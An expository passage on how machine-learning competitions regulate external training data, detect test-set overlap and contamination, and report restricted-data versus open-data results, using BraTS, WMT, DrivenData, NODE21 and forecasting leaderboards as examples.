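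Neither rule controls what the agent's language model learned in training. For example, one of the 12 targets is CAFA 5, whose answers nobody knew when the teams competed in 2023. The findings used to score it have since been published, and the training data of a 2026 model may include them. Jin and colleagues chose recent contests to reduce this risk and acknowledge that some remains.

They argue that any such knowledge affects the agent equally with and without the notes, so it might inflate both scores but not the difference between them. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it could fail if a note about the right general approach helped the model recall a particular solution it had memorised. Part of the gain credited to the notes would then come from contamination. Repeating the comparison on contests that are still running would avoid this, since their winning solutions do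 not exist yet.

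## Rules on external data and how they are enforced

New test cases can prevent overlap, but teams may still train on different data. Organisers try to give every team the same training data through rules, which in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a complete ban on external data to no limit.

### What each kind of rule makes equal

A ban on external data gives every team the same examples to learn from. DEEP-PSMA, the 2025 contest on prostate cancer scans, supplied 100 training cases and allowed neither external training data nor pretrained models. Teams could still differ in computing power and in how many versions of a system they had time to try. Outside data also has some influence through software such as nnU-Net, whose developers worked out its default settings on other datasets. The ranking only holds for a training set of about that size, and a different method might come first with 1,000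 cases.

Some organisers publish a closed list of permitted sources, as ChinaVoices did for its restricted track in 2026. This lets teams use external data without giving an advantage to those with private archives. Teams still choose their own mixture from the list, and if the list includes pretrained models, each one brings in training data that the organisers may know little about.

A looser rule allows any public data. DoseRAD2026, a medical contest, allows public datasets and pretrained models if they were available before it started on 10 April 2026, and teams must report what they used. The date stops a team from making its own archive eligible by publishing it halfway through the contest, but it doesn't ensure that rivals know about useful sources. To address this, the MISP Challenge, a contest on speech processing, requires teams to email the organisers about each source. The organisers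 list the sources on the website and accept no new ones once the evaluation set is out. A team can still gain by reporting a good source just before that cutoff, when its rivals have no time to train on it.

The word "public" is also ambiguous. A public model may have been trained on private scans, so a team that uses it can benefit from a hospital archive it could not access directly. The images in a dataset can be public while the best labels for them are not. Learn2Reg, a contest on aligning medical images, allowed public datasets in 2025 but barred non-public manual annotations. Without that rule, a team with radiologists could have labelled a public archive and kept the labels private.

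Private data may be acceptable if the organisers can inspect it. DrivenData, a company that runs competitions, applied this rule in a contest on transcribing children's speech, which ended in April 2026 and offered $120,000 in prizes across two tracks. Teams could train on private recordings if they had the legal right to use them, but to win a prize they had to be able to share the recordings with the organisers. This let the organisers check the result independently, but it didn't make the contest more equal, because other teams still didn't have the recordings.

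AudioMOS, a contest on predicting how people will rate synthetic speech and music, had a different exception. A team could use private data if it was willing to release either the data or its trained model afterwards (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025*). If the team releases only the model, other researchers can build on it but can't search its training data for test cases. TopBrain 2025's *participation rules* are less strict, allowing public and private data as long as the team discloses it.

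Competitions can also allow external data on condition that teams report their results without it as well. The BraTS design document for 2025 contains such a rule. Readers can then compare the two results, but the teams produce both themselves and have little reason to tune the version without external data as carefully as the one they hope will win.

Organisers can also leave training data unrestricted and limit the model's size instead. WMT (2026), the translation competition, does this in its constrained track, where a system must have fewer than 20 billion parameters. The limit keeps the systems roughly comparable in size, but one team may still have trained on far more text than another, or on copies of the test set.

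Some restrictions on data have little to do with fairness between teams. DrivenData accepted only external data and models whose licences allowed commercial use of the finished system, because it planned to release the winning programs as open source. It also banned tools such as ChatGPT that keep the data people upload. The ban protects the children's privacy and should also help keep the recordings out of the training data of future commercial models.

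### The BraTS rules from 2017 to 2025

BraTS has used several of these rules, sometimes in the same year. The table draws on the University of Pennsylvania's *Multimodal Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge 2017* (2017), the university's 2020 page, and a forum post about the 2024 rules by Ujjwal Baid, one of the organisers. The 2025 glioma rule has two versions. One is in the design document, and an organiser quoted the other from the task's web page to Voggenberger in *Allowed training Data*.

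| Edition | Public data | Private data | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not mentioned | Only with a second set of results from BraTS data alone | Not mentioned |
| 2020 | Only if declared, with a second set of results | Same as public data | Not mentioned |
| 2024, general rule | Yes, but not from other BraTS tasks | In an additional submission | Public ones, if not made from earlier BraTS data |
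| 2024, children's tumours (original rule) | No | No | No |
| 2024, generalisation across tumours | No | No | Not mentioned separately |
| 2025, glioma (design document) | Yes, with a discussion of the difference | Same as public data | Not mentioned |
| 2025, glioma (web page) | Yes, but not from other BraTS tasks | Outside the competition, in an additional submission | Yes, if not made from earlier BraTS data |

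The 2017 rule forbids using private data "for data augmentation", meaning adding outside data to the training set, unless teams also report results from the BraTS data alone and discuss any difference. Isensee and colleagues did this in their 2018 paper. The 2020 rule extended the reporting requirement to public data, which closed a gap, since a large public archive can distort a comparison as much as a private one.

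In both years the organisers depended heavily on the teams' own accounts. They sent out the test scans and gave each team 48 hours to upload its results. Because they received the outlines but not the programs that drew them, they could not run a second version of a system themselves.

By 2024, teams were submitting their systems in containers, which made a better rule possible. A team that used private data had to say so in its paper and submit an additional container, so the organisers could score both systems on the same hidden test set. However, the general rule now let teams add public data to their main entry, and according to Baid's post, only those that used private data had to submit an extra container.

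The paediatric task was originally much stricter. Its published description barred all additional data and any model pretrained on another dataset, "to allow for a fair comparison among the participating methods". Teams could use such data only for their scientific papers, and only if they also reported results from the paediatric data alone.

A competitor noticed that this contradicted Baid's post and asked which rule applied. The organisers replied that the new rule on private data also covered the paediatric task, and that they would correct the web pages and the description. The competitor welcomed the change but doubted that teams could retrain their models before the 31 July deadline, which the organisers did not extend. A late change like this favours teams that already have extra data prepared, because a team that had obeyed the ban would have to start looking for data with little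 time left.

Another competitor asked whether there would now be three submissions: one using only that task's data, one adding public data and pretrained models, and one adding private data as well. The answer was yes. A team that submitted all three would have given the organisers something close to the ablation few teams publish, measured on cases the team had never seen.

The task on generalising across tumour types remained closed to external data. Baid warned that teams using any other data, including data from earlier BraTS contests, would be disqualified immediately from the current contest and from future ones, and that the organisers would announce the disqualification on the forum. Besides keeping the contest fair, the ban preserves the task's scientific purpose, which is to test whether a system can handle tumours and patients unlike those it was trained on. A team's results would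 not show this if it had also trained on children's tumours from another BraTS task.

For the 2025 glioma task, the web page is better evidence of the rule used in practice than the design document, because an organiser quoted the page in reply to a competitor's question. A hospital's private scans could contribute to a winning entry under the design document, but under the web page's rule a system trained on them "cannot be part of the competition", although the organisers would still run it.

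The web page's rule excludes models pretrained on earlier BraTS data, but the winning paediatric system in 2025 included a network pretrained on cases from BraTS 2021, so the paediatric task presumably had its own rule. Competitors evidently found the restrictions hard to follow, since the 2025 BraTS forum has three threads with questions about permitted training data, restrictions on model training, and pretrained models.

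MICCAI, the medical-imaging conference that hosts BraTS, has a procedure that should make such contradictions less common. According to the *29th International Conference on Medical Image Computing*, it registers the full design of each accepted challenge in a public archive, and organisers must justify and document any later change and get it approved. The procedure only helps if organisers treat a new sentence about external data on a web page as a change to the design.

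### What is known about BraTS in 2026

The 2026 edition has no adult glioma task, so the 2025 glioma rule has no direct successor. BrainWorks (2026), the workshop that includes BraTS, lists three segmentation tasks (metastases, children's tumours and generalisation across tumours), one pathology task and one inpainting task, which involves filling in missing parts of a scan.

Entries from 2026 suggest that teams mostly used only the data provided. For the generalisation task, Grande and colleagues and Kirscher and colleagues used only the competition's data. For the metastasis task, *Brain Metastases Segmentation for BraTS 2026 Task 1* (Islam and Tabassum, 2026) describes training on 1,296 labelled cases from the official collection. These papers are consistent with a ban on external data but don't establish one, because teams can choose not to use data that the rules permit.

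The generalisation task still has the design that made a ban sensible in 2024. Its validation set includes tumours from children and from patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and earlier BraTS contests released labelled data on both groups.

The metastasis task would need a more careful rule because it reuses the 2025 training data. If the organisers carried over the 2025 ban on models "generated using previous BraTS data", it would exclude a network trained from scratch on the 2025 data, even though every 2026 team received the same patients' data. A rule that listed the permitted files would avoid this problem.

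### How "constrained" changed its meaning in translation

Language competitions have long divided entries into constrained and unconstrained systems. A forum exchange about a 2018 contest on detecting irony in tweets shows the older meaning of these terms. In *constrained vs unconstrained submition*, tigi (2018) asked what a constrained system could use. An organiser answered that it could be trained only on the provided tweets, but could also use dictionaries, lexicons and embeddings.

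Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and a program usually learns them from a very large collection of text. A constrained system could therefore contain a good deal of external data even in 2018. The organiser distinguished between data used to train the system and data used for "feature engineering", the preparation of its inputs. This worked as long as the embeddings were only one part of the system and it learned the task itself from the provided tweets.

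Large pretrained models have made limits on training data much harder to maintain. A language model may be able to translate before a team gives it any training examples, so most of the finished system's ability comes from outside the provided data. If organisers count the model as a resource, the limit controls very little, but counting it as training data excludes nearly every system that people would now want to use. Organisers could approve particular models, but they would have to keep updating the list.

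WMT redefined its tracks in 2025. Constrained teams could use any data, models and software with an open licence that permitted non-commercial use, so that other research groups could reproduce the work (WMT, 2025). The finished system had to have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the team had to publish its weights.

The 2026 wording is looser and lets teams use any data that leaves them free to release their weights for non-commercial use. A company could therefore train on private translations if it had the right to publish the model. Other groups could then use the model but not recreate it. The organisers say they "no longer restrict training data", though they still provide a recommended collection.

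The rules are more precise about model size. If a team combines several models, their parameters are added together, so two models of 7 billion parameters are within the limit but three are not. A mixture-of-experts model counts at its full size, even though it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. The limit applies only to the system that produces the final translation, so a team may use larger models to build it, for example by having a big model translate millions of sentences and training a small one on the results.

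This kind of constraint still has benefits. Small groups can build on last year's constrained systems, which anyone can download and the organisers recommend as starting points. The organisers also provide a tutorial for the best one, Hunyuan. The rules give teams a reason to publish their weights, because constrained systems are ranked only against each other. They also had priority for human evaluation in 2025, when the organisers could afford to evaluate only about 15 to 20 systems per language pair.

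"Constrained" therefore now means almost the opposite of what it meant in the irony contest. The 2018 rule limited the labelled examples but not the size of the model, whereas the 2026 rule limits the size but not the examples. Anyone who compares constrained results from different years without checking the rules could easily credit a method with a gain that came from extra data.

### Declarations, offline runs and retraining

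Most enforcement begins with asking teams what they used. CHIMERA, another medical contest, accepts a declaration in the algorithm's name, on its web page or in a publication. Putting it in the name is a good idea because people who look at a ranking may never open the paper. In the children's speech contest, the top teams had to list all their external data and pretrained models, then either certify that the licences allowed commercial use or give up their claim to a prize.

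Organisers don't always get the system descriptions they ask for. The AudioMOS organisers sent all 24 teams a template, but four teams returned no description.

An honest declaration can also be incomplete. The speech contest banned nine sources of children's speech, except for recordings supplied through the contest, and any model "known to have been trained on them". This rule doesn't exclude a model whose training on a banned source was never disclosed, though teams could hardly be expected to rule that out, since developers often keep their training data secret. A team that looks closely into a model's history is also more likely to find a reason not to use it.

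The MISP organisers read each team's technical report to judge whether its system complied with the rules. This will catch a team that misunderstood a rule and described what it did, but a team that knowingly used a forbidden source would leave it out of the report.

Offline execution is a stronger check, but it only blocks outside help while the system runs. CHIMERA's organisers run each container without internet access, so the system can't look up an answer or send the case to a commercial model. They have much less control over what the team put in the container. TopBrain limits containers to 10 gigabytes, far more than a list of answers needs, since 60,000 numbers fit into about a quarter of a megabyte.

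Organisers need the training code to find out what data a model was trained on. In a contest on extracting information from reports about young people's suicides, DrivenData required winners to hand over code that could reproduce their results and make predictions for new cases, with and without retraining. If the organisers retrain a model on its declared data and the score falls sharply, the team may have used data it did not declare. A small fall is weak evidence, because two training runs rarely give exactly the same result.

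DrivenData's rules also give a way to check whether a team trained on the test inputs. Running the training code with different test cases, or none at all, should produce the same weights. An organiser can delete the test files, train again and compare the weights. This would expose a team that had trained on pseudo-labels for the test cases.

Retraining is practical for a network that takes a day or two to train on one processor, but far less practical for a large language model. When a team has fine-tuned a pretrained model, the organisers can repeat the fine-tuning but have to accept the starting weights as they are.

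Penalties also vary. DrivenData can disqualify an entry or give the team a week to fix the problem, for instance by replacing a component whose licence conflicts with the rules. Allowing time for a fix is reasonable when the team has made an honest licensing mistake. The lifetime exclusion threatened in the BraTS generalisation task is meant for deliberate cheating, but it will deter cheats only if they have a real chance of being caught. Strict enforcement also requires clear rules. In the deepfake dispute, the organisers explained what they required only after the deadline. DrivenData did better in the speech contest, clarifying its rule on private data about seven weeks before the end.

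### Choosing a system with the test answers

In *Can we use external data?*, on a DrivenData forum, a competitor called juliaquinn described a way of using forbidden data that leaves no trace in the training code. This was during MagNet, a contest on predicting disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field from satellite measurements.

The measurements and the true values were both available on public websites. The organisers had removed the dates, or at least had not revealed the test periods, but juliaquinn worked out the dates of the three training periods by comparing the training data with the public records. The test data therefore had to come from the remaining years. The rules prohibited external data, and the organisers said that winners would have to reproduce their results, including the training, from the provided data alone.

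juliaquinn replied that a cheat could meet this requirement. The method would be:

1. Download the true values for the test period.
2. Train many versions of a system on the provided data only, with different settings.
3. Score each version against the downloaded values.
4. Submit the best version, with honest training code and the winning settings.

An auditor who ran the code would get the same model and the same score. The team used the outside data only to choose settings, not to train the model, and it can always say that it found those settings by luck or by testing on its own held-back data.

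The benefit is smaller than that of copying the answers, but it can be enough to win. As an invented example, suppose a team trains 50 versions of a model that are equally good on average, and luck on the particular test cases shifts each score with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of the 50 scores is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the team gains about 0.9 points by choosing that version. If some versions really are better, the secret test also helps the team find them, and part of the gain comes from having a better model.

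The organisers answered that they would audit the winners' training and prediction code and had "several ways" of checking compliance. juliaquinn called this naive and complained that the organisers were about to give away $30,000 without knowing whether the winners had cheated. Other competitors agreed that cheating would be difficult or impossible to prove.

Auditors cannot reliably detect undeclared validation data from a team's code, weights or score. Retraining the model with a different random starting point might reveal that the score depended on a lucky run, but it would not reveal how the team chose its learning rate or network size.

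It can be made useless, though, by testing the models on measurements from the following two years, as another competitor suggested, because nobody could have downloaded those during the contest. The 0.9 points gained by luck would then disappear. The organisers did require winning systems to work on a separate verification set, but how well this guarded against the problem depends on whether that data was already public.

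After the contest, juliaquinn alleged that the winners had overfitted to the test data and that their errors during magnetic storms were three to four times those of the best existing models. The organisers replied that the winning code was public and that the error figure covered only the most extreme measurements, so it could not be compared directly with other models' results. The exchange contains no evidence that anyone cheated, but the winners also had no way to prove that they had not.

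### The argument over fairness rules

*Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) argues that advancing a field does not require a fair contest. Brain tumour segmentation shows why someone might agree. Patients benefit from accurate outlines, whether or not the team that produced them had more scans than its rivals, and a ban on external data may keep the most accurate system out of the contest. The competitor who worried about the deadline in BraTS 2024 made a similar point, welcoming the new rule on private data because it "allows for better-performing models and will enable new techniques".

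The usual reply is that researchers also need to know why a system did well. The next team can copy a winner's method but not its private archive. The HECKTOR and BraTS organisers justify their rules by the need to compare methods. WMT's constrained track is also meant to make it easier for newcomers to enter. If private archives decide the results, small groups may stop taking part, and the field would lose their ideas.

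Restricting data does not always worsen results. In one AudioMOS task, the organisers' baseline was trained on 500 hours of audio that Meta had collected and labelled internally. Most teams beat it, and most of them had trained only on the contest's 2,950 clips. Huang and colleagues take this as some indication that more training data is not essential. This evidence is weak because the teams also used different methods from the baseline and might have done better with Meta's 500 hours.

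Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Biomedical image analysis competitions*, surveyed participants in 80 contests held with two medical-imaging conferences in 2021, with a median response rate of 72%. Exchanging knowledge was the main incentive, named by 70%, while only 16% named prize money. If these answers are accurate, a rule like HECKTOR's, which denies prizes to systems with extra data but still scores them on request, should put off few teams.

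The same survey suggests that asking teams for a second version of their system is a burden. Respondents had spent a median of 80 working hours developing their methods, and 32% said they had not had enough time. On the 20 forms returned by AudioMOS teams, most respondents said they were interested in all three tasks but chose one because they lacked time or computing power.

Researchers have surveyed organisers less systematically. For *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues collected 175 responses from language researchers about entering and organising contests, and turned the respondents' concerns into a checklist for organisers.

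Nissim and colleagues' argument is persuasive against bans that exclude strong systems altogether. It is much less persuasive against requiring teams to report a restricted-data result as well, since the better system can still take part and researchers learn more. The main objection to that requirement is the extra work, which organisers could reduce by asking for a second version only from the leading teams, whose results other researchers are most likely to cite.

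## How to report results so that systems can be compared like for like

A second, restricted-data result is useful only if the team produces it in the same way as the first and readers can see what changed. The procedure below suits a team writing up its entry, or organisers who train both versions themselves.

1. Declare every source. For each dataset, give the version, the number of examples, who labelled them and whether other teams can get the data. For each pretrained model, name the exact release and its known training data, and write "unknown" for anything the developer has not disclosed. Include data that served only to choose settings, label other examples or generate synthetic ones.
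2. Search the external data for test cases and remove every match before training. Report the number of matches and the search method. If the test set is hidden, the organisers have to run the search or supply a list of items to exclude.
3. Train the same method again on the restricted data alone. Give both versions the same amount of tuning, and score them on the same test cases with the same software.
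4. Report both scores, the difference between them and a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Rank restricted-data results only against one another. Open-data results can have their own ranking.

### Details that are easy to get wrong

Teams need "unknown" as an option because, as Arguello and colleagues point out, developers disclose too little about their language models' training data.

Results can also depend on who labelled the data. *BIAS*, a guideline for reporting medical-imaging contests (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), warns organisers about annotators who label the test cases and then label extra training data for only one team. It reports that this has happened. Even if the extra scans include no test cases, that team's system can learn how those annotators draw boundaries.

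Dataset names are unreliable for finding overlap. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasting models. They found the same electricity records called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. They also found two ride datasets that share a name, year and cited source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides.

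For a metric that averages over test cases, the confidence interval is simple to calculate. Subtract the restricted score from the open score on each of the n cases. If these differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the 95% interval is approximately

d ± 1.96 × s / √n

If one patient supplies several cases, the team should average the scores for those cases first, because they are not independent. AUC is not an average over cases, so for AUC the team can resample the test cases many times and recalculate both systems' scores each time.

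This interval covers only the variation due to which cases are in the test, so the team should also report the spread between training runs. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) is a set of leaderboards for machine learning on networks such as molecules. According to its *Leaderboards* page, teams must report the average and standard deviation over ten runs with different random starting values, or over three runs for one very large dataset.

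Rankings need the same caution as scores. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) resampled the test cases of segmentation contests held in 2015. When they ranked teams by Dice, the winner's first place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. In *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) give organisers free software to analyse and display this uncertainty.

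### A model results table

In this invented example, two teams enter a brain tumour contest with 400 test patients. Entries are scored by Dice times 100, and the restricted condition allows only the provided scans. One system, Alder, adds labelled scans from a public archive. The other, Birch, starts from a pretrained network whose developer has not published the training data. For the restricted version, Birch's team trains the same network from scratch.

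| Invented system | Restricted score | Open score | Paired difference | 95% interval for the difference | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 82.0 | 84.1 | +2.1 | +1.3 to +2.9 | 14 test cases, removed before training |
| Birch | 83.2 | 83.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 to +1.0 | Unknown |

Alder's differences have a standard deviation of 8 points across patients, so the margin is 1.96 × 8 / √400, or about 0.8.

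The intervals in the table compare two versions of the same system. Comparing Alder with Birch requires separate intervals, calculated from the two systems' scores on each patient. Suppose Birch's restricted lead of 1.2 has an interval of 0.2 to 2.2, and Alder's open lead of 0.6 has an interval of −0.4 to 1.6. Readers could then draw these conclusions:

| Column | What a reader can conclude | What remains uncertain |
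|---|---|---|
| Restricted score | Birch is the better method when both have only the provided scans | Which method would be better with more data |
| Open score | Alder scored slightly higher as a finished system, but the lead could be chance | How much of each score comes from the method |
| Paired difference | The archive scans improved Alder by about 2 points | Whether they would have improved Birch as much |
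| Interval | Alder's gain is larger than chance would explain, but Birch's may be zero | How much the scores vary between training runs |
| Overlap found | The 14 known copies did not cause Alder's gain | Whether the search missed any copies, and whether Birch's pretrained network had trained on test patients |

Without the restricted scores, readers would see only 84.1, 83.5 and the note on overlap. Many would think Alder was the better method, although Birch does better on equal data. Readers also could not tell whether the archive scans had helped Alder.

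If only Alder's restricted score is missing, the organisers should leave the cell empty and exclude Alder from the restricted ranking. They can't estimate the score from Birch's results. Subtracting Birch's gain of 0.3 from Alder's open score would give 83.8, well above the true 82.0, because the two teams added different data to different methods.

### Organisers who retrained the leading entries

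NODE21 was a contest to find lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer, in chest X-rays. haibo.nick.jin (2021) asked in *About External Training Data* whether teams could use outside data, and an organiser said they could if they declared it. The organiser added that algorithms selected for the contest's paper would be "retrained from scratch, all with the same data". Retraining was practical because teams also had to publish their code under an open licence.

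*Nodule Detection and Generation on Chest X-Rays* (2024) reports the results. The scores below are AUCs on the same 298 test images:

| System | As entered | Provided data only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.868 | 0.845 | −0.023 |
| Second place | 0.862 | 0.846 | −0.016 |
| Third place | 0.833 | 0.766 | −0.067 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0 |

The third-placed team had pretrained its networks on two collections of CT scans. Without these scans, its system fell from slightly above the baseline to well below it, so its good result probably came largely from the external data. The top two systems stayed ahead of the baseline, and the gap of 0.001 between them is far too small to show which is better.

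The changes do not measure the effect of external data exactly, because the organisers also reduced the number of images that the top two systems processed at each training step, to fit the programs into 12 gigabytes of memory. The paper is inconsistent about whether the second-placed system had used any pretraining, so its fall of 0.016 may have had little to do with external data.

The baseline is a bigger problem because the organisers apparently reused its original result instead of retraining it. The paper lists it as pretrained on everyday photographs, and the baseline's results, including its detection rates, are identical in both sets of figures. If the result was reused, the baseline kept the benefit of its pretraining while the third-placed system lost its own, so the comparison between them was unfair. Organisers who retrain entries should retrain their baseline too.

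### Guidelines and leaderboard labels

For a long time, readers often couldn't even find out the rules on external data. The 2018 audit by Maier-Hein and colleagues covered 549 tasks in 150 medical-imaging contests held up to 2016. In 85% of the tasks, the organisers did not state whether teams could add outside data. Because the audit covered rules rather than results, it doesn't show how often teams published a restricted-data score.

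The BIAS guideline was partly a response to these findings. Under item 9b, organisers must define their policy on training data, such as whether teams may use only the provided data or also public data and open pretrained networks. Other items cover the variability of scores and rankings, and who had access to the test answers and when. The checklist also calls for a description of each team's method, but does not specifically require a list of the training data each team used or a second score. Organisers can therefore complete every item in a contest paper without making a like-for-like comparison possible.

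Requiring organisers to fill in a form seems to improve reporting. In the 2018 audit, organisers had reported a median of 62% of 53 items. For the 2018 and 2019 MICCAI conferences, people proposing a contest had to complete at least 90% of a shorter list of 40 items, which included the training-data policy, and the median completed was 100%. The two medians are not directly comparable because the lists differed.

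Some leaderboards label individual results. As of August 2026, OGB's rules require a team to declare any external data, including pretrained models and raw text, and to mention it in the method's name, as in OGB's example "GIN (pre-trained on PubChem)". A label in the name is better than a note in a paper, because anyone who copies the ranking copies the label too. Tables for OGB's older datasets also have a column headed "Ext. data". For a competition in 2022, OGB banned external datasets altogether.

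GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard for forecasting models, marks possible leakage in a "TestData Leakage" column, which readers can use to sort the ranking. According to Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* page, as of February 2026, the maintainers added the column in August 2025 after several groups asked for fairer comparisons. Later that month, they added a "zero-shot" label for pretrained models that had trained on neither the test data nor GIFT-Eval's own training data.

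These labels are more informative than a single mark for external data, because they distinguish a model that may have trained on the test data from one that trained only on the permitted earlier part of the same records. But submitters supply the answers themselves, and correct answers can be hard to give. Meyer and colleagues describe this difficulty for a dataset of solar power output that exists in several collections at different time intervals. The developers of two models, TiRex and Toto, excluded it as a precaution. The developers of a third, Sundial, said they had removed overlaps but did not list them.

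GIFT-Eval also records whether a submitter has published code for repeating the evaluation. Readers can use such code to check a score, but usually not what the model was trained on. Neither leaderboard's submission rules require a restricted-data score alongside an open one, so readers can tell from the labels that a comparison may be unfair, but not how much the extra data affected the result.

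### When the team cannot retrain the pretrained model

Birch's team could train its network from scratch, but a team that builds on a large language model usually can't, because it doesn't have the model's original training data. The same network trained only on the provided examples would barely work.

If the restricted condition does not allow a model pretrained on external data, fine-tuning that model on the provided data alone does not produce a restricted-data result, and the team should leave the restricted cell empty. The team can still fine-tune the model with and without its own added data and report both scores. The difference measures the effect of the added data, but both scores include the benefit of the pretraining.

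Organisers have three main substitutes for retraining:

| Substitute | Differences in pretraining data | Overlap from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Every team starts from the same pretrained model | Removed | Every team starts with the same copies, but scores may still be too high |
| Only models trained before the test cases existed may enter | Remain | Prevented, if the dates are reliable |
| Organisers collect new test cases after the models are fixed | Remain | Prevented |

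As described earlier, a system's lead can come from its method, its data, or overlap between its training data and the test set. If all teams start from the same pretrained model, differences in pretraining data can't contribute to the lead. A date cut-off or new test data removes the effect of overlap. Using a common model and new test data removes both effects, although teams may still differ in the data they add during fine-tuning.

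A common pretrained model is unsuitable if teams want to compare pretraining. Organisers can instead supply a common pretraining dataset, as FOMO25 did for brain scans. GIFT-Eval offers one with about 230 billion data points, chosen to exclude the test data.

New test data is especially important in forecasting. Of the 401 datasets Meyer and colleagues identified, only 6% had never been in the training data of any of the 22 models, so almost any existing dataset would give at least one model an unfair advantage. *TempusBench*, a newer set of tests, uses 48 forecasting tasks from sources not known to be in any model's pretraining data, but developers could later train on those sources.

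Forecasting models can also benefit from data that contains no copies of the test data. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model trained on German share prices during the COVID-19 crash, which can "forecast" American prices over the same weeks because the same shock moved both markets. To prevent this, organisers have to apply the cut-off to the dates of measurement. A model tested on 2020 sales records that a company first publishes in 2026 would already have learned the pattern of the pandemic from other data. The M6 forecasting competition avoided the problem by scoring teams on future values of financial assets.

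In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman advises users to test models on their own data by forecasting from successive points in time. This is good advice for choosing a model, and private records are unlikely to be in its training data. But if the model was trained on related series from the same period, it may still do better on the old records than on future ones.

Researchers can also rebuild the models. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* describes new versions of widely used forecasting networks, pretrained only on proprietary and synthetic data and tested on 15 large public datasets. This makes the comparison between designs much fairer, but the scores don't apply to the models people download, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the proprietary data.

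A statistical correction is easier. *Recall Residualisation* describes asking a language model to recall the benchmark's values, then removing the part of its predictions that the recalled values explain. In tests with five language models and four benchmarks, this reduced correlations between predictions and true values from as high as 0.93 to 0.17 or less, which is strong evidence that memory played a large part. However, a model that does not remember a value may give a sensible estimate instead, so the correction could also remove real skill.

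### The cost of a second result and who should produce it

Training a second version of a system on only the provided data need not double the training time, because that version has less data to process. In NODE21, the winning system took about two days to train on the provided images and about six when the organisers added roughly 21,000 images with artificial nodules. The second- and third-placed systems each took about a day to train on the provided images.

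A hospital that can't share its scans can still report both scores, and the organisers can reproduce the restricted one. The hospital could send only fingerprints of its scans to be checked for overlap, though these would miss a different scan of the same patient. The organisers would still have to trust the hospital's account of what else was in its data.

A team has little reason to publish its lower score. If Alder's team reports both 82.0 and its open score of 84.1, while a rival reports only its open score, readers may think less of the more honest team.

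Organisers can change this by scoring both versions themselves and using the restricted scores for the official ranking. They also have to allow a second submission on the hidden test set, which BraTS did not do in 2018. NODE21's organisers did not need a second submission because they retrained the leading systems themselves. Entrants who read the forum knew about this plan more than a month before the final deadline.
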